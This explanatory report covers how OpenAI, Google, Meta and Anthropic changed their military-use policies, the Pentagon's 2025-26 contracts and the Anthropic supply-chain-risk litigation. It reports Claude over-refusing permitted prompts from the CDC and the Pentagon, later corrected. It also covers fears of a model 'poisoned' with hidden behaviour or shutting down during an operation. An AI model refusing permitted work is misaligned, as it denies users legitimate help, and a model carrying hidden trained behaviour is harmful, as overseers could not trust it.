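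Hassabis and Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI within an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). They believed that democracies should lead, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments sharing those values should work together. This closely resembles OpenAI's wording from the previous October, which listed freedom, fairness and respect for human rights.

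The argument is missing a step. Google was one of the world's leading AI developers while it refused to build weapons, so democracies could evidently lead in AI without Google building them. To justify lifting the ban, Hassabis and Manyika would have needed to argue that democracies need military AI specifically, and that they can't get good enough military AI unless companies like Google make it. Both claims are defensible. The first looks stronger after the war in Ukraine than it did in 2018, and the second is plausible if only a handful of companies make the best models. But Google did not make that case or explain why any limit on weapons or surveillance had to be removed.

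On the same day, Google published the version of its Frontier Safety Framework that contained the broad competitor provision. It withdrew that provision seven months later but has not restored the weapons pledge.

### Meta's exception for the United States and its allies

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone who accepts the licence and acceptable use policy can download and run them. The policy prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and for espionage.

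On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that Llama was now available to US government agencies working on defence and national security and to the private companies supporting them. He named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta also told Mobile World Live that it was opening Llama to agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which with the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

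Meta kept its ban on military use for everyone else. Deccan Herald described the change as an exception to the acceptable use policy, and a Brazilian or Indian defence ministry would still have been breaking the rules. Meta's change is the clearest national-security exemption of the three because it depended entirely on who the user was.

Clegg's reasons were partly commercial. He expected one open-source standard for AI to spread worldwide, as Linux and Android had, and wanted it to be American rather than Chinese. He also argued that Llama could help with logistics, track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defences. Oracle was using it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI, a defence contractor in which Meta had invested, was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Clegg did not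 distinguish this work from aircraft maintenance, though it is much closer to combat. He wrote that governments should use AI ethically and in accordance with international law, but he set no limit on weapons or targeting.

Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers at institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model into ChatBIT, a chatbot for military use. The evidence came from the researchers' own papers, which described a research project but did not establish that Chinese forces had deployed the chatbot. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and contrary to its policy.

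The report probably did not cause Meta's exception, since Meta could hardly have lined up fourteen partners in three days, though it may have affected the date or tone of the announcement. More importantly, the report showed how little the ban could do to stop a Chinese military laboratory, which has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a licence. Meta also cannot take back a model that someone has already downloaded. American contractors do fear such lawsuits, so the ban had kept Llama from the armed forces most likely to respect it. This is the best argument for Meta's exception, although Clegg did not use it.

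Any conditions that Meta still places on the use of Llama are hard to enforce. IBM, for instance, was supplying Llama to national-security agencies in data centres that the agencies manage themselves. Meta cannot monitor a model running there, so it depends on its customers to judge what is responsible and ethical.

*Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* noted that Anthropic also offered its models to US intelligence and defence agencies that month. Anthropic set its own terms, which later brought it into conflict with the Pentagon.

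### The Pentagon contracts of 2025

Meta's Llama reached the armed forces through contractors, while OpenAI and Google signed with the Pentagon directly. On 16 June 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. OpenAI described a project to improve administration, covering health care for service members and their families, data on purchasing, and cyber defence. All uses had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon's description of the contract covered frontline warfighting as well as office work.

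On 14 July 2025 the CDAO listed awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). The ceiling is a poor guide to what the Pentagon had agreed to spend, since it initially committed just under $2 million to OpenAI.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which it obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The contracts provided for refining models in areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies would brief officials on their models and likely future advances, join them in simulated crises, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return, they could receive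 briefings on military operations and threats. Google would also inform the Pentagon about how adversaries use AI.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer independent assessments. The objection is fair, but the developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so the Pentagon should still ask them.

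Much of Google's other defence work in 2025 was ordinary computing. In August it won a $48 million contract to modernise systems at the Defense Logistics Agency, which manages military supplies (Kelly, 2025, *Defense Logistics Agency selects Google Public Sector*). In December Google Cloud (2025) announced that its Gemini models would be the first on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff, and would be used for unclassified work.

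Google could probably have taken both jobs under the 2018 pledge. But in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, says the software will help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, which was also the purpose of Project Maven. Whether this counts as office work or as help with killing depends on the footage and on how the military uses the analysis, and Google's principles no longer distinguish between the two.

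### What the rules allowed before and after

The table shows how the published rules apply to three things a US military customer might want. The entries for Google cover only its AI Principles, but the terms for a particular product could add further limits.

| Rules | Sorting maintenance records | Picking out targets for an officer to approve | Designing a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before January 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
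| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Allowed with OpenAI's approval | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Google, before February 2025 | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Google, afterwards | Allowed | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Meta's Llama, before November 2024 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Meta's Llama, afterwards | Allowed | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

OpenAI kept the strictest written rules of the three. Its October 2025 *Usage policies* barred customers from using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, including conventional ones, or to automate high-stakes national-security decisions without human review. Any national-security or intelligence use needed OpenAI's approval. In one sense this brought back part of the old ban, because an army that signed up for ChatGPT without approval would again be breaking the rules, but OpenAI could now approve such use.

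OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited the "use" of weapons without defining "use", so it was unclear whether the ban covered software that ranks possible targets for an officer but does not fire. OpenAI removed the ambiguity in July 2026, when it published its principles for national-security partnerships. Under these principles, uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but they need closer scrutiny if they automate substantial parts of the process. OpenAI also declined to distinguish offensive from defensive operations, arguing that the same capability can serve either purpose. Such a distinction had previously made the Anduril project easier to justify.

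Even the weapons ban is less firm than it was. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November keeps the ban but lets OpenAI grant particular partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions", which it does not specify. OpenAI's national-security principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, decisions to use force without appropriate human judgement, and evasion of the law, but they do not list weapons development among the uses OpenAI refuses to support. In January 2024 the weapons ban expressly applied to the military, but it now looks like a rule for the general public that OpenAI can waive for a government it trusts.

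### The case for lifting the bans

Supporters of defence work argue that democracies have a right to defend themselves and need good technology to do it. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, complains in a 2025 book that a generation of founders talked about lofty purposes and then built photo-sharing apps. Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes service members juggling a dozen chat windows and copying information between machines by hand, which is slow and causes mistakes. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril, argues that responsible investment in defence technology helps deter unnecessary wars.

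All three make money from defence contracts, and Brose is now Anduril's chief strategy officer. That financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong. Brose's example is persuasive, because an error in copying coordinates can kill the wrong people and software could prevent some of those errors. Stephens's claim about deterrence is harder to test, and it assumes that an adversary will be deterred rather than build the same thing.

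Frank Kendall, who spent decades at the Pentagon under both parties, makes a more modest argument. He expects armed forces to adopt any technology that gives them an advantage, and thinks the task is to manage it and keep applying the laws of armed conflict. This is perhaps the strongest reason for a careful company to take part, since a company that stays out has no influence over how the military uses AI. But that reason holds only if the company uses its influence to insist on limits, and Google gave up its published limits before it signed its 2025 contract.

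The other main argument is that most military work is not violent. Fortune (2024) found that much of the Pentagon's AI work was routine office work. OpenAI's old ban covered this work, along with veterans' health care and the protection of civilian software, with no obvious benefit to anyone. This is a good reason to narrow a ban on all military use, but it doesn't justify removing Google's pledge, which had never covered that kind of work.

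### The case against

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, objected in 2024 that a ban on weapons alone leaves most of warfare open. She expected OpenAI to support military operations as long as its products were not directly involved in developing weapons, narrowly defined. She said it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a warfighting platform while denying any part in weapons, because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. The Anduril partnership later that year matched much of her prediction. Software that helps decide whether a missile hits a school or a barracks contributes more to the result than the missile's casing does.

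Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the timing of OpenAI's change notable, given the use of AI to target people in Gaza, and said the new text was so vague that it was unclear how OpenAI would enforce it. Khlaaf warned that language models were biased, invented facts and were too inaccurate for warfare, so using them would probably increase harm to civilians. Models have improved a lot since then, which weakens her point about accuracy. But better models create another problem, because an officer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row is unlikely to check the next one carefully. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2026 principles that people reviewing a system's output may defer to it or have no time to check it.

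Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge who studies AI in military conflict, thinks the 2025 contracts show that the companies' statements of values are illusory. That seems too strong for OpenAI, which has kept some real prohibitions. Still, in two and a half years OpenAI went from banning all military use to allowing help with targeting, and each step was small enough to defend by itself. Critics of competitor clauses fear a similar gradual erosion. Meta told people what it was doing, but OpenAI and Google did not draw attention to what they had removed, so staff and customers who had relied on the old promises had no chance to object beforehand.

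Supporters of lifting the bans can argue that public law is a better check on an army than a company's terms of service, but the law can only work as a check if someone can see what the army is doing. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, reports that Congress and the public often cannot tell whether military AI complies with the laws of war. Because many of the systems are proprietary, the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor them. The Pentagon has also sharply cut back its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. Emile Ayoub, a lawyer at the center, says leading AI companies have portrayed too much regulation as a danger to national security. That argument is hard for companies to defend when they ask the public to rely on the law instead of their old promises.

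## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term

Google and Meta relaxed their limits on military use, leaving public law as the main constraint. Anthropic also loosened its rules for the military but kept two limits stricter than the law, and in February 2026 it refused to give them up. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. The designation excludes the supplier from certain government contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts and, on largely the same facts, won in one and lost in the other.

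### What Anthropic let the military do

The fullest account of the dispute is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two cases. A court grants summary judgment when the parties don't genuinely dispute the facts that matter, so Anthropic and the government agree on most of what happened.

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's safeguards are much more limited. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't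 intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into an enemy's networks. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. For example, Claude might identify an object as a military target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike.

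Anthropic could enforce these two limits only by contract. It couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model, so it depended on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

For a long time the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract in July, and in August the GSA agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

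### The memorandum, the ultimatum and the refusal

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two. Under that offer, the Pentagon could apparently have used Claude to pick out targets, provided a person decided whether to fire.

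Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued by email from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 and traded draft contract language. Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. His main worry about surveillance was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

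On 9 January 2026, with the talks unresolved, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. As the D.C. Circuit noted in its 8 April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The demand made of Anthropic was now policy for every supplier. Hegseth could no longer accept Anthropic's two limits without making an exception to his own rule, and other companies could then have asked for the same.

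The dispute also became public. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Press reports quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael complained about the "noise". The publicity later mattered in court because the judges had to decide whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements or for refusing the Pentagon's terms.

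Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

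Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values, and that some uses go beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably.

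### The President's order and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. He said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

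Within days, the Treasury, the State Department, the GSA and other agencies began ending their use of Claude. Some of the agencies had little or no role in national security, including the housing finance regulator.

Michael set out the formal reasoning in a four-page memorandum on the risk from Anthropic, written on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. Michael argued that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto", and that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. He added that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and had claimed an approval role in military operations. He later explained the last charge by saying that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one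 of the two limits.

On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The deal fell through, and on 5 March the chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In April, Anthropic announced that it was offering a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to press reports, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around the same time.

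### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under them to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A provision Congress adopted after a 2010 Senate report on attacks against military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
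| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national-security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
| Main procedural safeguard | Consultation inside the Pentagon and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency may delay if the need is urgent |
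| Where Anthropic sued | Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit |

Under either law, the Pentagon must decide in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. Both laws seem to have been written with spies and saboteurs in mind. But one refers to "any person", which plainly includes an American company. The other refers to "an adversary", which is an odd term for a company that already holds a Top Secret clearance.

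The words "otherwise manipulate" in § 4713 are harder to interpret. A court could read them in light of the preceding words, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and conclude that the supplier must intend harm, in which case Anthropic is hardly a supply chain risk. It could also give them their ordinary meaning. A company that builds limits into its product, even openly, might then be manipulating how the product works, and Anthropic may well be a supply chain risk.

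### Judge Lin's ruling

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government's actions, rejecting "the Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. In her final ruling, on 27 August, she ruled against the government on almost every claim.

Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons for the designation. The government therefore had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and Lin held that it had not shown this. The two limits had been in force for two years, but nobody in the government suggested that Anthropic was a security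 risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government's lawyers also said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided the designation by signing.

She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by blacklisting the company without first giving it notice or a chance to respond. She saw no urgency that could excuse this.

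Lin concluded that Congress meant § 3252 to address hidden acts such as hacking and planting malicious code, not open insistence on a contract term. Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The Pentagon had not explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered. Lin found that the Pentagon's reasons looked like a pretext because Hegseth had announced the outcome before anyone wrote them down.

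The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon could choose another supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but doesn't give it a right to sell Claude to the military on its own terms.

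### The D.C. Circuit and the unnamed conflict

On 8 April Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered Anthropic's case under § 4713. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and, without answering them, compared the harm to each side. They found that Anthropic's was mostly financial and fairly contained. They noted that the exclusion covered only work for the Pentagon, and that Amodei had told his staff the public saw Anthropic as heroes and had made its app the second most popular in the App Store. They did not think Anthropic's harm justified managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

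The D.C. Circuit did not name the conflict, but it was most likely the war with Iran, which began with American and Israeli strikes on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's post. The court record contains almost nothing about Claude's role in it. Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the armed forces could presumably still use Claude during the war. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out that it was strange to demand a product while calling it a risk.

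The record does describe an earlier disagreement about an operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Lin found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the events of 27 February that the company had no objection. If the conflict in the April order was the war with Iran, the executive's question concerned an earlier operation.

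At the oral argument on 19 May, Katsas and Rao doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas was concerned that "the model is still unpredictable" and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. In the opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk covered by § 4713. He reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for, and that the dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting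 of Anthropic* (2026), the opinion also refers to the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an important operation to fail.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards. Whether the notice was prompt is debatable. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received a notice on 4 March but not the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.

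### Could Anthropic restrict the military's Claude?

The two courts seem to contradict each other on this question, but they were mostly describing different things.

Michael's memorandum relied on the fear that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a battle. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't. Once it hands the model over, it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Nor can it send out updates as a phone maker does. To update Claude, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. In court the government stopped defending the idea of a remote switch and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training hidden behaviour into it before delivery. The Pentagon had been auditing its existing Claude models for malicious changes but did not claim to have found any.

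The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned with what Anthropic does to a model before delivering it. Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, a set of principles about matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. If an officer asked Claude to help plan a raid, it might refuse the request as harmful without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

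Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic can't access the Pentagon's networks but Claude can still refuse an order because of how Anthropic trained it. Lin's finding refutes the most alarming claim in Michael's memorandum, but it doesn't fully resolve the majority's concern.

The evidence for that worry is fairly thin, however. The best-documented refusals, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Claude turned down some of the agency's prompts, perhaps because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice. The Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that Claude had refused some of its requests too, according to Courthouse News. Even so, Anthropic's willingness to correct unwanted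 refusals when a customer reports them suggests that it does not intend sabotage.

Unpredictability is also a weak reason for excluding one supplier, because every large AI model is unpredictable. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the chance of an unexpected refusal makes Claude a supply chain risk, the same reasoning would apply to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which all train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a computer and communications trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors less certain about what could count as a risk.

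Anthropic stands apart because it refused the "any lawful use" term. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that a company with strong views about autonomous weapons would one day train those views into its models, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone, and that the models would then refuse some military tasks. Testing would catch many such refusals but not all, since testers can't try every situation that arises in a war. That risk is a good reason to test carefully or buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude on a Pentagon project where a refusal would delay the work by a few minutes.

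### Why the courts reached opposite results

The statutes' wording explains part of the difference. A judge can hold that Anthropic is not "an adversary" under § 3252 and still find that it falls under § 4713, which covers "any person". But both laws also refer to sabotage and malicious functions, so the D.C. Circuit also had to read the remaining words broadly. Frazier criticises that reading in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

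The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, which the government's lawyers did not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, a much narrower measure because a defence contractor can still use Claude for its other customers.

The rulings are hardest to reconcile on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to sign. The same official made both designations on the same day. The ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit's finding, since Hegseth threatened the designation if Anthropic rejected the term and then carried out the threat. The insults, the breadth of the ban and Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's. Anthropic may have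 been bound to lose its Pentagon work once it refused, and its public criticism may have helped turn the loss of a customer into an attempt to cut it off from a large part of the economy.

Lin also examined the alternatives more closely. The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help it do so. The government replied that this would not have addressed the use of Claude in other contractors' products. Lin pointed out that this reason did not appear in Michael's memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules can also keep a supplier out of subcontracts.

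### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. According to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary probably omits a "not" by mistake, since that argument would have supported the majority. At the May argument she noted that Congress had written the law for hostile nations and other bad actors, Courthouse News reported. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her as seeing no "evidence of maliciousness" and calling the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

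On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, which means by the full court instead of a three-judge panel. Appeals courts grant few such requests. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the split between the two courts and Henderson's dissent make the request stronger than most. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote.

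Under § 4713, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it until the D.C. Circuit rules. Lin's ruling covers the wider measures. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A second appeals court may therefore have to decide whether the Pentagon was punishing speech.

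### Who should decide what the military may do with a model

The best argument for the Pentagon is that Congress and the President should control military use of AI because they, unlike Anthropic's chief executive, answer to voters. Suppose a ship's defences use Claude, and missiles are arriving faster than sailors can approve each shot. If the law allows the ship to fire automatically but Anthropic's contract forbids it, the captain must break the contract, lose the ship or telephone the company. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed the telephone call. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers, because officers would need to know which company's rules applied to each piece of software.

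Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) that the federal government, "including Congress", and not any company, should set the terms of war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts Lin's view that the words "national security" can't end judicial review, but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful uses. His mention of Congress raises a difficulty for his own side, because the "any lawful use" rule came from a Pentagon memorandum, not a law.

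Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. An engine maker can warn an air force not to fly above a certain altitude without claiming authority over the air force. In his email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were based on what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and where they go wrong, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise. The refusal also wasn't really a veto, because the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from, as Hegseth himself said. When Google left Project Maven, the programme continued with other contractors.

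Fifteen outside briefs in the D.C. Circuit supported Anthropic, including several from groups with no obvious stake in its profits. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed one, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed another. Thayer's was the only outside brief that supported the Pentagon.

The engine comparison works well for autonomous weapons but poorly for surveillance. Claude might be very good at sifting through Americans' phone records, and that skill would be part of the danger. Amodei's objection to surveillance is that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. Plenty of people would agree, but this is the kind of political judgement that the Pentagon says belongs to elected officials. His stronger argument is that a company may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, even if it's legal, as long as the customer is free to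 go elsewhere.

The argument from reliability also holds only while the models are unreliable. Amodei based his objection to autonomous weapons on what "today's technology" can do, and the technology is improving quickly. If Anthropic's own tests showed that Claude made fewer mistakes than a trained crew, the company would have to drop its limit on autonomous weapons or find another reason for it. Better models would not weaken its case against mass surveillance, which only a change in the law could address.

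## The Pentagon agreements other developers signed in 2026

While the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, it was also arranging replacements. Until February 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the systems the military uses for its most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). By the start of May several competitors had agreed to supply classified networks, and every company whose terms are public had accepted some version of "any lawful use". The agreements differ mainly in how much control each company kept over its model.

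### Who signed, and on what terms

xAI came first. On 23 February, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, a defence official confirmed that xAI would let the military use its model, Grok, on classified systems. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and it has apparently published no limits of its own on surveillance or weapons.

OpenAI followed on 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's post against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes", and lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and told it that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

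In late April, Google amended an existing contract so that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reports. Google has not published the text, and most of what outsiders know comes from a report in The Information that other outlets quoted. According to PYMNTS, the two sides agreed that the Pentagon "should not" use the system to conduct mass surveillance at home, or to run autonomous weapons or choose their targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the contract language quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

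On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with Google, Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and others, according to *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026). *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems*, a summary on the news aggregator FeedBagel, lists seven suppliers in all, adding OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and a start-up called Reflection. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor. Having several suppliers also makes it easier to do without one that refuses a contract term.

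| Company | Lawful-use term | Limit on domestic surveillance | Limit on autonomous weapons | Who controls the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted | No deliberate surveillance of US persons, even with bought data | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
| Google | Accepted | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance, possibly unless people oversee it | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight and control | Google, but it must help to adjust them on request |
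| xAI | Accepted | None published | None published | Not public |

### Which limits go further than the law

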